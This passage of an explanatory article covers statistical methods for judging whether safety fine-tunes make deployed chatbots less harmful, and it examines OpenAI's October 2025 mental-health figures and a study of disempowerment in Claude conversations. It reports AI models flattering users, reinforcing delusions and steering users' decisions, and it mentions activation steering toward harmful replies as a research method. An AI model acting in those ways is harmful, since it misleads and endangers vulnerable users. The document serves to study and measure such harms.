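A quick switch also lets the developer compare the days just before and after it, when the mix of requests has had less time to change. But other changes can fall within the same few days. During the sycophancy incident, OpenAI updated the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, late on a Sunday. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous model that took about 24 hours. A chart of daily sycophancy rates could hardly have separated the effects of the two changes.

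### Difference-in-differences

Suppose the developer also runs a homework assistant that stays on the old model throughout. Its harm rate rises from 60 to 102 per 100,000, while the updated assistant's rises from 99.5 to 135.4. A difference-in-differences analysis uses the change in the homework assistant's rate to estimate how much the updated assistant's rate would have changed without the fine-tune.

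| | Before | After | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated assistant | 99.5 | 135.4 | +35.9 | 1.36 |
| Untouched product | 60 | 102 | +42.0 | 1.70 |
| Estimated effect | | | −6.1 | 0.80 |

Subtraction and the ratio of ratios use the same data but make different assumptions about how the updated assistant's rate would have changed without the fine-tune. Subtraction assumes a rise of 42 per 100,000, to 141.5, in which case the fine-tune prevented about 6 harmful replies per 100,000, a 4% reduction. The ratio of ratios assumes a rise of 70%, to about 169.2 per 100,000, in which case the fine-tune prevented about 34, a 20% reduction.

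In this invented case, the ratio gives the right answer. It works when risky requests grow by the same proportion in both products. Subtraction would be better if a news story added the same number of severe requests per 100,000 to each. At the old model's harm rate of 5% on severe requests, about 840 more of them per 100,000 would raise either product's overall harm rate by 42 per 100,000.

Earlier data can help the developer choose between the difference and the ratio. Suppose that in the previous quarter, with both products on the old model, the untouched product's rate rose from 50 to 60 and the other's from 83 to 99.5. Both rates rose by about 20%, but the absolute increases were 10 and 16.5, which supports using the ratio. One quarter is still weak evidence, so the developer should report both results and explain its preference.

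The launch must also not affect the untouched product. If people refused by the new model take their requests to the homework assistant, its harm rate goes up. Suppose these requests account for 10 of the 102. Without them, the homework assistant's rate would have risen only to 92, and the ratio of ratios would show a fall of 11% instead of 20%.

### How much rates vary without a new model

A difference in rates between two releases means little if rates vary just as much during a single release. Williams and colleagues measured how much OpenAI's misbehaviour rates varied within deployments and between adjacent ones, excluding weeks with less than half the usual sample size. Across misbehaviour categories, the median variation was greater within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, variation between adjacent deployments was greater, so the largest changes tended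 to come with a new model.

They caution that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so some of the variation may come from changes to the assistant rather than to its users. Chance probably adds some too, since a single week contains fewer conversations than a whole deployment. Whatever the cause, rates can change substantially under the same model name, which complicates any comparison of two periods.

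In the production figures for hateful content, the result depends on which periods are compared. The rate fell by about half between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it more than tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, from 11.4 to 39.0 per 100,000 replies. A developer should plot the weekly rate for the whole period for which it has comparable labels, and mark each change to the system prompt on the chart.

### Fine-tunes that follow a spike

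Developers often retrain a model because harm has recently increased. This makes a later fall likely even if the retraining does nothing. Suppose an assistant's weekly harm rate varies randomly around 100 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 15. The highest rate in 12 weeks will be about 124 on average. If the developer launches a fine-tune after that week and compares it with the next one, it should expect the rate to fall by about 20% even if the fine-tune has no effect.

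This is regression to the mean, which also affects tests built from a model's past failures. It can distort an interrupted time series, because a spike just before the launch tilts the earlier trend upwards. Difference-in-differences doesn't remove it unless the untouched product had the same spike. The developer should use a long period before the launch and repeat the analysis without the weeks that prompted the fine-tune. A randomised test avoids the problem, because both arms return to normal together.

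Some spikes reflect real changes in use or attention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's mental-health improvements in August and October 2025 followed disturbing emails from users and the sycophancy incident. News coverage of such cases could lead more distressed people to try ChatGPT, or discourage them from using it. Coverage can also change what a company looks for. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress when the first reports arrived, but later began to. If a company starts looking after a spike, the number of cases it detects can rise while the true rate falls.

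### Other changes made at the same time

A company worried about harm rarely changes only the model. Suppose it launches its fine-tune together with a filter that blocks half of all harmful replies. On the new mix of requests, the harm rate would be 169.2 per 100,000 without either change and 67.7 with both. That is a 60% fall, but the fine-tune alone would have cut the rate by only 20%.

Random assignment can separate these changes if the developer uses four arms:

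| Harm rate per 100,000 | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 169.2 | 84.6 |
| New model | 135.4 | 67.7 |

The design also shows whether the changes affect each other. If the filter already blocked every harmful reply that the fine-tune prevents, the two rates in the right-hand column would be equal. A developer that can't run four arms could launch the filter a few weeks after the model, but each launch would then need its own before-and-after comparison.

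OpenAI's sycophancy update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testing each change separately couldn't rule this out, so developers also have to test the combination they plan to release.

A router can change without a new launch. OpenAI continuously trains the GPT-5 router on signals such as when users switch models and which replies they prefer. If both arms of an A/B test share a router that learns from them, users' behaviour in one arm can affect how requests are routed in the other. The developer should freeze the router during the test or train a separate one for each arm.

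A policy change can alter the mix of requests by changing who may use the assistant. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI planned to introduce age verification and a more restrictive model for teenagers. If this moves teenagers' conversations to another model, the main model's harm rate may fall even if its behaviour stays the same. The developer should keep including teenagers' conversations in the service's overall harm rate, but compare the old and new versions of the main model only on adults' requests.

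## Checking how much chance and unmeasured differences could explain

A fall in the adjusted harm rate can come from the fine-tune, chance, or unrecorded differences between the periods. A developer can rarely rule out the last two, but it can calculate how large each would have to be to produce the whole fall and judge whether an effect that large is likely.

### How many replies to grade

To detect a change in the harm rate from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, graders need to read about

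$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[\theta_0(1-\theta_0)+\theta_1(1-\theta_1)\big]}{(\theta_0-\theta_1)^2}$$

replies from each period. Here $\alpha$ is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and $1-\beta$, the power, is the chance of detecting a real one. With the usual choices of 5% (two-sided) and 80%, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

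| Change to detect | Graded replies per period | Expected harmful replies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5 to 79.6 per 100,000, all requests | 355,000 | 353 and 283 |
| 5 to 2.5 per 100,000, one rare harm | 940,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 5% to 4%, severe requests only | 6,700 | 335 and 268 |

The top and bottom rows both describe a 20% fall, and detecting it takes roughly 300 harmful replies from each model in both cases. Precision depends mostly on the number of harmful replies, so having graders read hundreds of thousands of answers to harmless requests, such as those for recipes, is wasteful. With 200,000 replies per period, a developer has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about a quarter from a rate of 100 per 100,000. If the starting rate is 5 per 100,000, the fall has to be about nine tenths for the same chance of detection.

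### Grading more of the severe requests

A developer that has labelled its full logs by severity can choose how many replies to grade in each stratum. For a fixed total, the most precise overall rate comes from making that number proportional to $p_s\sqrt{r_s(1-r_s)}$, the stratum's share of traffic times the standard deviation of its harm label. For the invented assistant's old model, this means taking about 14% of the graded replies from severe requests, which make up 1% of traffic. In round numbers:

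| Stratum | Graded per period | Harmful, old model | Harmful, new model | Share in the old mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 50,000 | 5 | 4 | 95% |
| Borderline | 24,000 | 240 | 192 | 4% |
| Severe | 14,000 | 700 | 560 | 1% |

These 88,000 replies per period give the same statistical power as 355,000 chosen at random. But 945 of the old model's replies in this sample are harmful, or 1,074 per 100,000, which is more than ten times the rate in traffic. Weighting each stratum's harm rate by its share of traffic corrects this, giving estimates of 99.5 per 100,000 for the old model and 79.6 for the new one. That is a 20% reduction, with a 95% interval of 6% to 32%.

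Because of the weights, one harmful reply in the benign stratum adds 1.9 per 100,000 to the overall estimate, about 27 times as much as one in the severe stratum. Mislabelling a few dangerous requests as benign can therefore change the result substantially.

OpenAI has a more elaborate tool for choosing what to grade, called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which it describes as a combination of logistic classifiers and reasoning models that identifies high-value data for safety evaluation. Presumably the classifiers, which need little compute, search a great many conversations, and the reasoning models examine the promising ones.

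To estimate how common harmful conversations are from a sample targeted at finding them, a developer has to know each conversation's chance of selection and weight the conversation by the inverse of that chance. For example, a conversation with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20. The estimate leaves out any conversation that had no chance of selection.

### Intervals for rare counts

The benign stratum has only 5 harmful replies from the old model and 4 from the new one. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for such small numbers, and its lower limit falls below zero for counts of three or fewer. An exact interval, based on the Poisson or binomial distribution, is better. For 5 harmful replies in 50,000, it runs from 3 to 23 per 100,000.

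The exact method gives an interval for the ratio of the two models' rates that runs from an 84% fall to a nearly fourfold rise. The overall result can therefore be convincing even when the data provide almost no evidence about whether the fine-tune made replies to ordinary requests worse. A count of zero also has an interval, so if graders found no harmful replies to 14,000 severe requests, the true rate could still be about 21 per 100,000.

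All these intervals assume that replies are independent, but replies to the same user usually aren't. If each user contributes $m$ graded replies and the correlation between their harm labels is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, called the design effect. If 670 people on a small service each send ten severe requests and $\rho$ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 6,700 graded replies give about as much information as 3,500 independent ones. The developer can allow for this by resampling users at random many times, keeping each user's replies together, and recalculating the result each time.

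Clustering by user matters less on a very large service. The invented assistant gives 100 million replies a day, so a sample of 14,000 severe requests includes about one in 2,000 of those made over four weeks, and few people appear in it twice.

Replies from the same week also resemble each other, and grading more of them doesn't reduce the uncertainty this creates. If weekly harm rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 per 100,000, as in the earlier example of a fine-tune launched after a spike, the difference between two four-week averages has a standard error of 10.6, even if graders read every reply. A fall of 20 per 100,000 is then less than two standard errors. This standard error is often the more realistic measure of chance when comparing two periods, and adjusting for the request mix should reduce it by removing some of the weekly variation.

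### Testing many harm categories

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. A developer who tested 20 independent categories at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change even if the fine-tune had changed nothing. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each category needs a p-value below 0.0025. Detecting the change from 99.5 to 79.6 would then take about 675,000 random replies per period instead of 355,000.

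The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the changes announced. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.0025 (5% divided by 20), and accepts it and all those before it. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, the procedure accepts the first three, while Bonferroni accepts only the first.

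Naming one main harm before looking at the data, and treating the rest as secondary, is simpler than correcting for multiple comparisons. These corrections also suit claims of improvement better than searches for side effects, because a strict threshold could hide a real problem, while a false alarm about a category that seems to have got worse only means some extra grading.

### Harms too rare to sample

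Some harms are so rare that any realistic sample of graded replies would contain too few of them to estimate their rate. Recent research tries to estimate the probability of such harms without waiting for them to occur, but most of it does not estimate the harm rate in traffic.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a model answers a given request harmfully. They first showed that one reply per request isn't enough to estimate this. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When the models chose the most likely next word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, Llama answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once and Qwen 64%.

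To avoid drawing so many replies, they use importance sampling:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful replies.
2. Draw replies from the unsafe version and have a grader label them.
3. Weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of replies drawn.

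For instance, suppose 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely there as in the original. The estimated probability of harm in the original is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues found that their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own models but outsiders usually can't.

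The estimates also varied greatly with wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, it was 28%. The lower figure is far too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples, but even a much smaller gap would matter when comparing deployment periods, because two requests that any severity classifier would put in the same stratum can carry very different risks.

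Other methods extend risk estimates from single requests to many. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast the highest risk among a deployment's many requests from the riskiest requests in a small test. According to Angell and colleagues, this forecast measured a request's risk by the probability of one fixed harmful text, because sampling took too much computation. Angell and colleagues used their own risk estimates instead, and predicted the highest risks in 70% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests from the other 30%. The predictions were reliable, but both parts came from the same set, and next month's traffic might differ from the requests tested.

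Another approach breaks a tiny probability into likelier steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be treated as the last of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before. *SCARCE* (2026) uses a form of this approach, subset simulation, and learns from data how close each case is to failure. In a test on altered images of handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of the traditional version.

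*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar step-by-step search without access to a model's weights. It estimates the probability of severe resource consumption in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. A second language model generates the prompts, so the estimates can show which of two models is riskier on a common set of prompts, but not how often the public would encounter the behaviour.

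There is still little evidence from realistic harms for most of these methods. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics, but Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measured the readability of children's stories from a small model. Good estimates are also hard to tell from bad ones when the true probability is one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for judging such estimates and reports that one simplifying assumption about a model's internal activations led mainly to overestimates for rare events.

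When judging a safety fine-tune, these methods are most useful for a short list of disastrous replies that the developer wants to keep below some limit. They can't replace a count of harmful replies in traffic.

### Negative controls

More data reduces the error from chance but not from unmeasured differences. A negative control, which is a comparison where the fine-tune should have no effect, can help detect these differences. If the developer finds an effect anyway, something other than the fine-tune is affecting its figures.

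A harm category that the fine-tune didn't target can serve as a control. If the training covered only self-harm and poisons, the adjusted rate of copyright violations should stay about the same. A 15% fall in that rate would suggest a change in the grader, the requests or the rest of the system. But the effects of safety training can spread beyond its target, as they may have done with Claude's sycophancy. The developer should therefore investigate a change in the control category rather than simply subtract it from the main result.

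A control that shows no change is reassuring only if the suspected problem would have affected it. For example, requests for song lyrics could stay the same while messages from distressed users became milder. A harm that involves the same people, such as bad medical advice to distressed users, is a more sensitive control, but the fine-tune is also more likely to affect it. The control also needs enough harmful replies for a change to be detectable.

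As another control, the developer can repeat the whole analysis around a placebo launch date, chosen so that the old model was in service throughout the periods being compared. This is the earlier check on two months with the same model, and repeating it for many dates shows how much the result varies when the model hasn't changed. If 19 placebo dates produce changes between −8% and +9%, a fall of 20% at the real launch is the largest of 20 changes. That would happen by luck about one time in 20 if the dates were interchangeable, but they aren't quite, because neighbouring dates share most of their data. The developer should also leave out dates near changes to the system prompt or filters.

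### E-values

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value in 2017 to express how strong unmeasured confounding would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For a reduction, the analyst first inverts the ratio. A 20% fall is a ratio of 0.8, so $RR$ is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and $E$ is 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25), or about 1.8.

An E-value of 1.8 means that an unrecorded feature of requests could explain the whole fall if, after the developer's adjustments, it were 1.8 times as common in the before period as in the after period and made harmful replies 1.8 times as likely. A feature weaker in one of these respects would have to be stronger in the other. For the smallest fall in the 95% interval, 6%, the E-value is only about 1.3.

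The E-value can't show whether such a feature exists. Features that nearly double the risk are common with AI assistants, though an unknown one might be hard to imagine in a study of diet and heart disease. In the running example, severe requests are twice as common in one period as in the other and 100 times as likely as the rest to draw a harmful reply. Among severe requests, explicit plans draw harmful replies four times as often as hints. An unmeasured feature with that fourfold effect could be enough even if it were only 1.36 times as common before the fine-tune as after. An E-value of 1.8 is therefore weak protection here, and developers should always compare the E-value with the strength of the features they did measure.

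The E-value is even less useful for assessing other changes made on launch day. A new filter applies to every request after the launch and none before it, so it automatically meets the condition on how much more common it must be in one period than the other. It could then explain a 20% fall by blocking just a fifth of harmful replies. The E-value also doesn't account for chance or grading errors.

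### Requests without a match

An E-value also can't account for types of request that appear in only one period. In the earlier example, image uploads make up 4% of the new traffic, and the old model's overall rate on the new traffic could be anywhere between 162 and 4,162 per 100,000, compared with 169.9 for the new model. The fine-tune could therefore have done anything from raising the overall rate by about 8 per 100,000 to lowering it by almost 4,000 per 100,000.

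Even with bounds this wide, the developer can calculate how low the old model's rate of harmful replies to image requests would have to be to change the conclusion. The two models would have the same overall rate if the old one gave 188 harmful replies per 100,000 image requests, compared with the new model's 1,000. The fine-tune therefore reduced harm overall unless it made the assistant more than five times as harmful on image requests, which is unlikely. A developer that still has the old model can check by having it answer the image requests.

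### Tipping points

Hidden differences between requests in the same stratum could also explain the drop. If the severe requests after the launch were easier to handle safely than those before it, the severe harm rate could have fallen from 5,000 to 4,000 per 100,000 even if the fine-tune had no effect.

Three possible hidden differences help gauge how much easier requests after the launch would have to be to explain the drop in harmful replies. First, some severe-looking requests after the launch might be harmless text, such as passages from novels, that never draws a harmful reply. Second, explicit plans, which made up half of severe requests in the before period, might have become rarer. Third, the before period might include a wave of jailbreaks that drew harmful replies 20% of the time and had stopped by the launch.

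| Hidden difference among severe requests | Enough to erase the fall in the severe stratum | Enough to erase the overall fall on the new mix |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless lookalikes, only in the after period | 20% of severe requests | 34% |
| Explicit plans, 50% of severe requests before | down to 33% | down to 22% |
| Jailbreaks, only in the before period | 6% of severe requests | 10% |

If a fifth of the requests classed as severe in the after period are lookalikes that can't elicit harmful outputs, an unchanged model's rate on severe requests would fall from 5,000 to 4,000. Erasing the overall result would take more than this. The fine-tune also lowered the rates on benign and borderline requests, so the new model would have to be worse than the old one on genuinely severe requests.

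The jailbreak row is the most worrying. Severe requests were 1% of traffic before the launch, so a wave of 6 jailbreaks in every 10,000 requests could produce the entire fall in the severe stratum. Allowing for chance lowers all these thresholds. At the cautious end of the interval, lookalikes could account for the entire fall if they made up only about 6% of severe requests.

Differences of this size are easy to find by reading the requests. Harmful replies are rare, but the hidden groups would be common among severe requests. If people read 200 severe requests from each period, without seeing dates or replies, they should find about 12 of the jailbreaks in one sample and none in the other. A fall in explicit plans from 50% to 33% would also be clear, since it is more than three standard errors. Reading won't reveal a change in unstated intent, so a developer who suspects one should have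 both models answer the same requests.

### What to publish

With the counts and the request mix, a reader can recalculate every rate, try a different mix and repeat the tipping-point analysis. The entries below are for the invented assistant.

| Item | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Periods | Exact dates, such as the four whole weeks before the launch and the four after it, with any excluded days and the reasons |
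| Unit and standard | Harmful replies per 100,000 replies, the policy text that defines harm, and the rate per user if refusals might cause retries |
| Counts | Replies graded, harmful replies and distinct users in each stratum and period, and how the developer chose the sample |
| Request mix | 95% / 4% / 1% before and 92% / 6% / 2% after, how the developer assigned severity, and any requests found in only one period |
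| Grader | Model version and instructions, whether they were the same for both periods, and how many of each model's flagged replies people confirmed |
| Simultaneous changes | Dates of changes to filters, routing, the system prompt, features and eligibility |
| Unadjusted rates | 99.5 before and 135.4 after |
| Adjusted rates | 99.5 to 79.6 on the old mix and 169.2 to 135.4 on the new mix, with an interval for the reduction and the features used to adjust |
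| All categories tested | Every harm category examined, including those that got worse, and which one the developer named in advance as the main outcome |
| Unmeasured differences | Results for control categories and placebo dates, and the smallest hidden difference that would erase the result |

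## Published claims of safer production behaviour examined

Three sets of published figures are relevant to whether ChatGPT and Claude have become safer in production. None includes all the information needed to judge this, so readers have to work out which effect the company measured, what else changed, whether the mix of requests stayed the same, who graded the replies and which other explanations remain.

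### OpenAI's October 2025 reductions

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, with a version trained to respond better to distress. On October 27, OpenAI compared the new version's production results with those of the version released on August 15. Replies that fell short of OpenAI's standard were 65% less frequent both in challenging mental-health conversations and in conversations about self-harm and suicide, and about 80% less frequent in conversations that suggested emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

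OpenAI published these reductions without the underlying rates, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. It also left out the dates of the two measurement periods, the number of graded replies and any margin of error, and it didn't mention adjusting for changes in requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, repeats the range of 65% to 80% without describing a method.

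The claims also seem to cover different effects. OpenAI credits the model update for the falls in the mental health and emotional reliance figures. For self-harm, it credits "additional safeguards and the improved model", so that figure is better read as a change in the whole service.

Several other things changed between August and October. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models and would add parental controls within a month. Reminders to take breaks during long sessions were already live. On September 28, ChatGPT's head Nick Turley said the company had started testing the new routing, which could switch models for a single message (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 3 update changed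 the routing again, so that sensitive conversations went to the new GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model.

Suppose someone who prefers the older GPT-4o writes an alarming message. In August, GPT-4o would have answered it. In late September, a reasoning model might have answered, and after October 3, GPT-5 Instant would have. OpenAI doesn't say which models' replies it counted. If it counted only GPT-5 Instant's, the later period includes conversations that would not have reached that model in August. Those conversations may well be harder than average, and if so, the 65% figure understates the improvement. If OpenAI counted replies from every model, some of the fall comes from the routing, because GPT-4o answered fewer distressed people.

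The effects of the other changes are less clear. Break reminders may have shortened some of the long conversations in which safety training tends to weaken, but they may have been active throughout both periods. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, which would affect the figures only if graders gave credit for a hotline that the app displayed.

A change in requests is unlikely to explain reductions this large. Suppose that in August, 40% of replies fell short in the harder half of the challenging mental-health conversations and 4% fell short in the other half, for an overall rate of 22%. An unchanged model's rate would fall by 65% only if the harder conversations shrank from half of the total to about a tenth in roughly two months. The E-values are 5.2 for a 65% fall and 9.5 for an 80% fall, compared with 1.8 for the invented assistant's 20% fall.

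A smaller shift could still distort the estimated effect. If hard conversations fell from 50% to 40% of the total, the old model's rate on the new mix would have been 18.4%, and the fine-tune would account for a 58% reduction rather than 65%.

Grading is probably the bigger uncertainty. OpenAI taught the model and tracked its performance with the same detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations. Part of the improvement could therefore be a closer fit to the grading criteria. OpenAI doesn't say whether it graded August's replies by October's guides, and it warns that its tools change over time and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

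OpenAI accepts some false alarms from its detector to catch more of the rare conversations it is looking for. If a larger share of the flagged conversations were harmless in October, the measured rate would fall even if the model had not changed.

### Fixed conversations and clinicians' ratings

OpenAI published two other kinds of evidence with the production figures. It had both versions of GPT-5 answer more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind, and automated graders scored the answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 replies, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, not the earlier version of GPT-5.

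| | Mental health | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired replies in production, against August's GPT-5 | −65% | −65% | about −80% |
| Compliant replies to fixed conversations, August's GPT-5 to October's | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| The same test, as a change in undesired replies | −89% | −61% | −94% |
| Undesired replies according to clinicians, against GPT-4o | −39% | −52% | −42% |

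All the results show an improvement, and each makes up for a weakness in another. A shift in traffic can't affect the fixed conversations, and the clinicians' judgments don't depend on an automated grader. Together, the results make it very likely that the new model handles such conversations better than both older ones, but they don't confirm that the reduction in production was 65% rather than, say, 45%.

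The improvements differ in size partly because they are measured against different models. GPT-4o and the August version of GPT-5 may have failed at quite different rates, so a 39% improvement over one doesn't contradict a 65% improvement over the other.

OpenAI also built its tests around conversations that existing models were not yet handling well. Such tests favour a newer model even when the older one generates new responses to them, as it did here.

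The addendum has some evidence that this matters. Disallowed replies fell by 47% and 44% on two self-harm tests that already existed when the August model launched, but by 90% or more on the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. That gap may also reflect where the training was concentrated, so it doesn't measure the bias alone. The August model's self-harm scores are higher in the addendum (87% and 81%) than in the main post (77%), perhaps because the addendum counts only disallowed content as a failure, while the post scores compliance with the desired behaviour. The October model's scores are closer together, at 93% and 89% in the addendum and 91% in the post.

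Disagreement among the clinicians probably made their estimates of the reduction smaller. Two clinicians agreed about a reply only 71% to 77% of the time. If they disagreed only because each made independent mistakes, 74% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 15% of the time. A true fall in undesired replies from 60% to 21% (a 65% reduction) would then look like a fall from 57% to 30% (a 47% reduction). Some disagreements surely reflect differences of opinion rather than mistakes, but the true effect could still be larger than the clinicians' figures.

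The addendum also includes nine test categories, such as harassment and advice on crime, that had little to do with distress and so are close to negative controls. The new model did better in eight of them, and the median category had 26% fewer failures. A change in requests can't explain this, because the conversations were fixed. Either the distress training had wider effects or the October update included other improvements. On a test of factual questions, the share of false answers rose slightly, from 49% to 52%.

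A single compliance figure can also hide this kind of trade-off within mental health. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compares three OpenAI models on the same scenarios. In the mental-health scenarios, the score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.03 out of 10 with GPT-4o to 8.95 with GPT-5-mini, while the score for the safety of the advice fell from 9.79 to 9.28. OpenAI's October update was to a different model, but users of that model could face the same trade-off.

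### What outsiders found

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Princeton, tested GPT-5 over almost the same interval. Another language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, starting from 14 opening messages. The researchers ran these conversations in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of a benchmark that had used the same openings in mid-August. GPT-5 also graded the replies for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back.

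In August, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one in GPT-5's replies. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, which makes it a useful control, because a change in the grader or the simulated user should have affected its scores as well.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, however, and this comparison used the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the ChatGPT website in October, GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse than it did through the API and still averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per turn. They have no August results from the website, so they can't show that ordinary users saw the same reversal.

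Newer models also did better in other tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an M.I.T. lab found the new model significantly better in simulated mental-health crises. In August 2026, the evaluation group Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, so app users may have had a different experience.

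None of this shows how many people were harmed. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* ends its account of the October figures with a hope for data, within six months or a year, on whether the harms themselves had become less common. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test developed with more than 80 licensed experts, but it too scores replies to test conversations. OpenAI could find out how much of the October reduction came from the model by using its deployment simulation to replay August's conversations through both versions.

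### Disempowerment in rated Claude conversations

The second set of figures points towards more harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. A conversation has this potential if it could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments with the assistant's, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

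The first sample was 1.5 million ordinary Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. It appeared in less than 1% of software development conversations, which made up around 40% of the total. Moving ten percentage points of traffic from software to relationships and lifestyle would therefore raise the overall rate by at least 0.7 points, even if Claude behaved the same way within each topic.

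Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough to show a trend, so Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the company keeps longer. They sampled 563,612 of these, about 43,000 for each month from October 2024 to October 2025 and fewer from November. Disempowerment potential became more common over the period, especially after May 2025.

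The same models labelled every month's conversations under the same instructions, so a change of grader can't explain the rise. The labels are still fairly coarse. More than 95% were within one severity level of a human's rating, but a one-level error can move a conversation from mild, which the main trend leaves out, to moderate, which it includes.

A more basic difficulty is that the labels describe the user as well as Claude. Action distortion potential, for instance, is rated moderate when a user regularly asks what to do and hands over significant decisions. If more people started doing this, the measured rate could rise without any change in how Claude answers a given message. The trend therefore measures the relationship between users and the assistant and can't be read as a harm rate for the model alone.

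Sharma and colleagues considered whether a changing mix of topics could explain the rise in disempowerment potential. The six riskiest topics became more common, while software's share fell. But disempowerment potential also increased within the riskiest topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain it.

That argument doesn't show how much of the rise comes from the change in topic mix and how much from higher rates within topics. In an invented example, risky topics grow from 15% to 25% of conversations and their rate rises from 8% to 12%, while the rate for all other topics stays at 1%. The overall rate rises from 2.05% to 3.75%. Kitagawa's formula attributes 0.8 percentage points of this rise to the higher rate within risky topics and 0.9 to the change in topic mix. Anthropic could publish the same calculation with its monthly figures.

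The rise also seems to extend beyond personal conversations. Across the months, software's share of rated conversations correlated at −0.92 with the rate of disempowerment potential within software. Since software's share was falling, that rate was probably rising, though from a very low level. For mental health the correlation was +0.92, which Sharma and colleagues consider consistent with users preferring such conversations. But almost any two series that both rise over 14 months will be strongly correlated, so this is weak evidence about what users want.

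Even a higher rate within one topic doesn't necessarily mean that Claude got worse. Signs that users were vulnerable increased more than any other risk factor, and by November 2025 about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues think users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or that more people who were vulnerable may have started leaving ratings. They doubt that people's lives had become so much harder in a year.

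The people who give feedback may also have changed because Claude improved at other things. If fewer users complain about broken code, every other kind of conversation makes up a larger share of the ratings. The proportion of thumbs-down ratings fell from 24.3% in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. If the only change had been the disappearance of some complaints, none of them involving disempowerment, the share of rated conversations that involved disempowerment would have risen by about 11%, which could explain only part of a large increase.

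The timing is ambiguous too. Sharma and colleagues describe a sharp increase around June 2025, which began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But they point out that the rise continued over several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused an immediate jump. That counts against the simplest explanation, that the new models gave the same people worse answers from the first day. A slower effect is still possible, because users may have adopted the models gradually or learned over time to rely on them. The researchers also suggest that new models could change who uses Claude, how users behave and who leaves ratings.

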